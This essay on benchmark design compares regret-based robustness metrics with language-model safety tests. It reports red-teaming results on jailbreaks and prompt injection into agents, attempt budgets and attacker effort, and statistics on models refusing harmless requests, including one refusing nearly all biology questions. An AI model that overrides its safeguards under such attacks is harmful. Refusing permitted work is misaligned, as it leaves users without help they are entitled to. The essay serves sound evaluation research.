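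A comparison can change the ranking only if the best possible result differs from one situation to another. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed such a comparison in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Let $u(a,s)$ be the result of choosing $a$ in situation $s$. The regret is the difference between the best result available in that situation and the result obtained, and Savage's rule picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret:

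$$\min_a\ \max_s\Big[\max_{a'}u(a',s)-u(a,s)\Big]$$

Suppose two students may face either an ordinary exam or one so badly misprinted that everybody scores 0. On the ordinary exam, one student would score 90, the best possible mark, and the other would score 20. Both have a worst score of 0, so comparing worst scores can't separate them. A student's regret is the best possible score on an exam minus the student's own score. On the misprinted exam both students have a regret of 0, because nobody could do better. On the ordinary exam their regrets are 0 and 70, so the largest regret is 0 for the better student and 70 for the other.

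Dennis, Jaques and colleagues applied this idea to training in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). One program builds environments, such as mazes, for another program to learn in. If the builder is rewarded when the learner fails, it can wall off the goal, and the learner gains nothing from an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded the builder for how much better a second learner did than the first. Both learners get the same result in an impossible maze, so the builder gets no reward for making one.

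Large perturbations resemble impossible mazes, but regret doesn't remove them in the same way as long as the original label stays the right answer. When the attacker moves −5 to 0.3, for example, the answer A would have earned the point. Every altered input keeps its original label, so some answer always earns the point. The best possible result is therefore always 1, and the regret is 1 whenever the classifier's answer differs from the original label. Averaging each input's largest regret gives exactly one minus adversarial accuracy, so the ranking of classifiers stays the same.

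Comparing a model with the ideal answer in hindsight is unfair because that answer depends on the original input, which no classifier can see. A fairer benchmark would be a predictor that sees only the altered input and must give it the same answer whatever the original was.

Suppose the benchmark treats every test input within 5.5 of the altered number as an equally likely origin. The number 3 could have come from any of the five class B inputs or from the class A inputs −1 and −2. B is the right answer in five of these seven cases and A in two, so answering A has a regret of 3/7. At 0.3, all ten inputs are possible origins, five from each class, so neither answer has any regret.

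| | Accurate | Fragile | Reversed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret at any altered number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average regret over random changes | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The accurate classifier has no regret anywhere, because on each side of 0 its answer is at least as likely as the other one. The fragile classifier has a regret of 1 in its strip just above 5.1, which only class B can reach. The largest regret therefore reveals the fragile classifier, but it can't rank the three that fail. The average regret can rank those three, but it equals the benchmark's 77% minus the average score, so fragility doesn't show up in it either.

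The benchmark must also be computed without using the attacker's plan. If the attacker moves all of class A to 0.4 and all of class B to −0.4, a predictor designed for this plan can score 100% by answering A at 0.4 and B at −0.4, because the plan reveals the original labels. The accurate classifier would score 0% and have the largest possible regret. The tester therefore has to fix the probabilities of the origins in advance.

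On photographs, comparing models with a benchmark based only on the test images would make little difference at the usual radii. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels can't be altered into the same image until the radius reaches about 27/255. If the test images are similarly far apart, any image altered by at most 8/255 could have come from test images of only one class. The benchmark then always gives the original label, even where people see something else, so regret again equals adversarial error.

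Dennis and colleagues estimated the best possible result with a second learner. A tester could similarly use a second classifier that is given only the altered image, and count a failure only if that classifier gives the original label and the tested one doesn't. With the accurate classifier as the benchmark, the ten numbers give scores of 100%, 0%, 0% and 50%, in the order of the table above. Suggala and colleagues' method gives the same scores. It also relies on a trusted classifier, so a mistaken benchmark would distort both methods' scores.

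## Do tests of language models have the same weakness?

Tests of language models have part of this weakness. They usually report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that make a model give a harmful answer or take a harmful action. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score of zero, much as a constant predictor keeps the same accuracy at any perturbation radius. When attackers get enough attempts, most models fail at least once, so recording only whether a model failed no longer separates better models from worse ones.

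A clearly harmful request always has a right answer, which is to refuse. If every model fails a test made up of such requests, they fail because the attacker had a large budget, not because the inputs were impossible to handle.

### Refusing everything

A model that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label gets only 10%, but a language model that refuses every request gets 100% on a test made up only of harmful requests, because refusing is always the right answer. Testers can fix this by adding harmless requests and counting how many the model refuses.

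Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 models that anyone can download. Two language models judged more than 7 million answers. The table shows results on OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look risky, and adds a hypothetical model that always refuses.

| Model | Harmful requests it complied with | Harmless requests it refused |
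|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% |

The first three models nearly tie on harmful requests, but Falcon and Llama refuse more than ten times as many harmless ones as Qwen. Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of answering harmful ones (−0.03), so models that refused more harmless requests did not tend to be safer. The two judges agreed closely about needless refusals but much less about harmful answers, so the order of the first three models on harm means little.

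Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both rates for requests in seven languages. In Anthropic's chat product, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and its predecessor, Fable 5, to 99.54%. But Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests, while Fable 5 refused 0.59%. Without the product's standing instructions, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless requests, but it responded harmlessly to only 94.67% of harmful ones.

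A second test in the same document used 61 malicious coding requests and 61 permitted ones, and ran each ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, but Sonnet 5 helped with 96.9% of the permitted ones and Mythos 5 with 99.0%. Sonnet 5 therefore failed to help in about 19 of the 610 permitted runs and Mythos 5 in about 6, and two difficult prompts could account for the difference.

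A model can refuse nearly every question on a subject. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 would have scored well on a test containing only harmful biology requests. Vals AI published one set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, and another that included answers from the older model that takes over when Fable 5 refuses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

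Some researchers combine the two rates into one score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $P$ is the share of its refusals that concern harmful requests. If half of the requests are harmful, a model that always refuses has $R=1$ and $P=0.5$, so it scores 0.67. A model that refuses half of the harmful requests and no harmless ones gets the same score. If 90% of the requests are harmful, always refusing scores 0.95. The combined score therefore depends on the mix of requests, and reporting the two rates separately avoids this.

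### Agents that complete fewer tasks

An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. An attacker may plant instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent should ignore them and finish the user's task. An agent that does nothing also resists every such attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) therefore recommends reporting the attack success rate together with how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. It criticizes an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, for reporting only attack success.

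*CT0* (2026) compares several guards, which are programs meant to stop an agent from following planted instructions. It tests them on 32 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, with two fixed attacks on each task.

| Guard | Successful attacks, out of 64 | Tasks completed without an attack, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1 | 4 | 13 |
| S2 | 2 | 22 |

The two guards allow similar numbers of attacks, and the difference of two could easily be chance. But the user loses ten tasks with S1 and only one with S2. A third guard, which matches fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

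*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that none of 43 attacks on a small Llama model succeeded, with or without a defence. The model completed 11 of 12 ordinary tasks without the defence and 10 of 12 with it.

The loss of usefulness is clearer in *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to 0.0%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the benchmark generated new attacks, 8.2% succeeded despite the filter, so the 0.0% was partly due to the weakness of the fixed attacks.

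A defence doesn't have to disrupt ordinary tasks this much. *LivePI* (2026) reports a defence that reduced attack success to 0%. On a separate suite of 123 ordinary tasks, it blocked 0.11% of the agent's actions and sent 0.89% for review. These percentages probably count individual actions, since 0.11% of 123 tasks is less than one task, so they don't show how many tasks the agent finished.

Models can also tie because the attacks are too weak, as classifiers can when the radius is too small. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), no attack succeeded on a suite of office tasks, even against an undefended agent. The agent read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 19% of the time on banking tasks and 58% on workplace chat tasks, so defences could be compared only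 on those two suites.

### When every model fails at least once

Many tests count a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts, although the model is no weaker. The number of attempts therefore affects the score much as the radius does for images. Suppose one model fails on 2% of attempts and another on 20%:

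| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking the first model | 2% | 18% | 98% |
| Chance of breaking the second model | 20% | 89% | 100% |

The gap grows from 18 points to 71, then shrinks to 2.

Anthropic reports a real example. The security company Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan later repeated the test on the same scenarios with a stronger program. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before it acts.

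| Model | Earlier program: attempts | Scenarios broken | Stronger program: attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, no reasoning | 0.15% | 4 | 40.30% | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning | 0.3% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |
| Opus 5, reasoning | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Fable 5, reasoning | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |
| Fable 5.1, reasoning | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |

The stronger program broke Sonnet 5 (without reasoning), Opus 5 and Fable 5 in all 40 scenarios, although their failure rates per attempt ranged from 40% to 91%. The earlier program had separated the models, breaking them in 4, 27 and 31 scenarios respectively. The right behaviour was the same in both tests, so the tie comes from the stronger attacker.

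Counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeds at least once can also hide an improvement. An extra filter that checks material before the model acts on it reduced the stronger program's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% per attempt, but the program still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

Model rankings can change with the attacker's strength, as they do with the radius. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attack program but worse against the stronger one. However, Fable 5.1's figures include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which responds when a safety filter blocks a request. The stronger program's attacks succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

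Success per attempt can't fully replace the scenario count, which shows whether a persistent attacker can get through at all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Gray Swan's program deliberately explores many unproductive paths, so a low rate per attempt doesn't mean that a model is hard to break. Attempts on the model in that report rarely succeeded in any subject, but the program still broke most scenarios in every subject except biology and chemistry, where it broke fewer than half.

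Other tests measure attack success after different numbers of attempts, much like plotting adversarial accuracy at several radii. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15 for Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5. Most models from other developers were between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts, so this benchmark still separates models.

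Real success rates can rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Attacks probably fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their formula may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or attackers learn from earlier attempts.

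### Measuring the attacker's effort

The effort needed to break language models can separate them even if they all eventually fail, much as the distance to the nearest failure can separate image classifiers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, states that the institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tested. It compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The attacks the testers found worked about equally well on both, but an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system and more than 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

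The time an expert needs also depends on what attackers already know. The first system had a publicly known weakness, while the testers had to develop a new attack for the second. If somebody published that attack, the next person might need only minutes, so the 40-fold difference could shrink without any change to either system.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measures attack effort in queries instead of hours. An attack that succeeds in a single step gets full weight, one that needs more steps gets less, and a failed attack gets none. Two models that fail on every request can therefore get different scores if one takes more queries to break.

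Neither attacker effort nor perturbation distance penalizes a model that gives the same response to every input. An attacker could spend unlimited time on a model that always refuses and never succeed, just as changing an image by any amount won't change a constant predictor's answer. Testers still need to report needless refusals or completed tasks alongside the attacker's effort.

### Requests without a clear right answer

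Language-model tests usually avoid the problem of invalid perturbations because a judge reads the model's response instead of comparing it with a fixed label. If an attacker rewrites a harmful request until it asks for something harmless, a harmless answer doesn't count as a successful attack. But the score then depends on the judge, and the two judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used often disagreed about which answers were harmful.

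Ambiguous requests are closer to the solid grey image, which could have come from any class. A website's owner and an intruder might use the same words to ask for help testing the site for vulnerabilities. If a test labelled the owner's request "help" and the intruder's "refuse", no model could get both right from the words alone. Anthropic avoids this conflict in its coding test by listing such requests as permitted, so a model that refuses them loses points.

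Graders have the same difficulty judging answers. Without the product's instructions, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses was almost two percentage points lower than Opus 5's, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict and marked many such answers as failures, even though many of the answers also discouraged drug use. Part of the gap therefore depends on how strictly graders judge such answers.

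Unlike an image classifier, a language model can give a partial answer. When asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Mythos 5.1 helped with the scene but left out the words of the call. A model can also ask why the user wants something, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 tends to do this. But users can lie, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't check.

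Checking who the user is gives the developer information that isn't in the request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos. The owner and the intruder can then get different answers to the same request.
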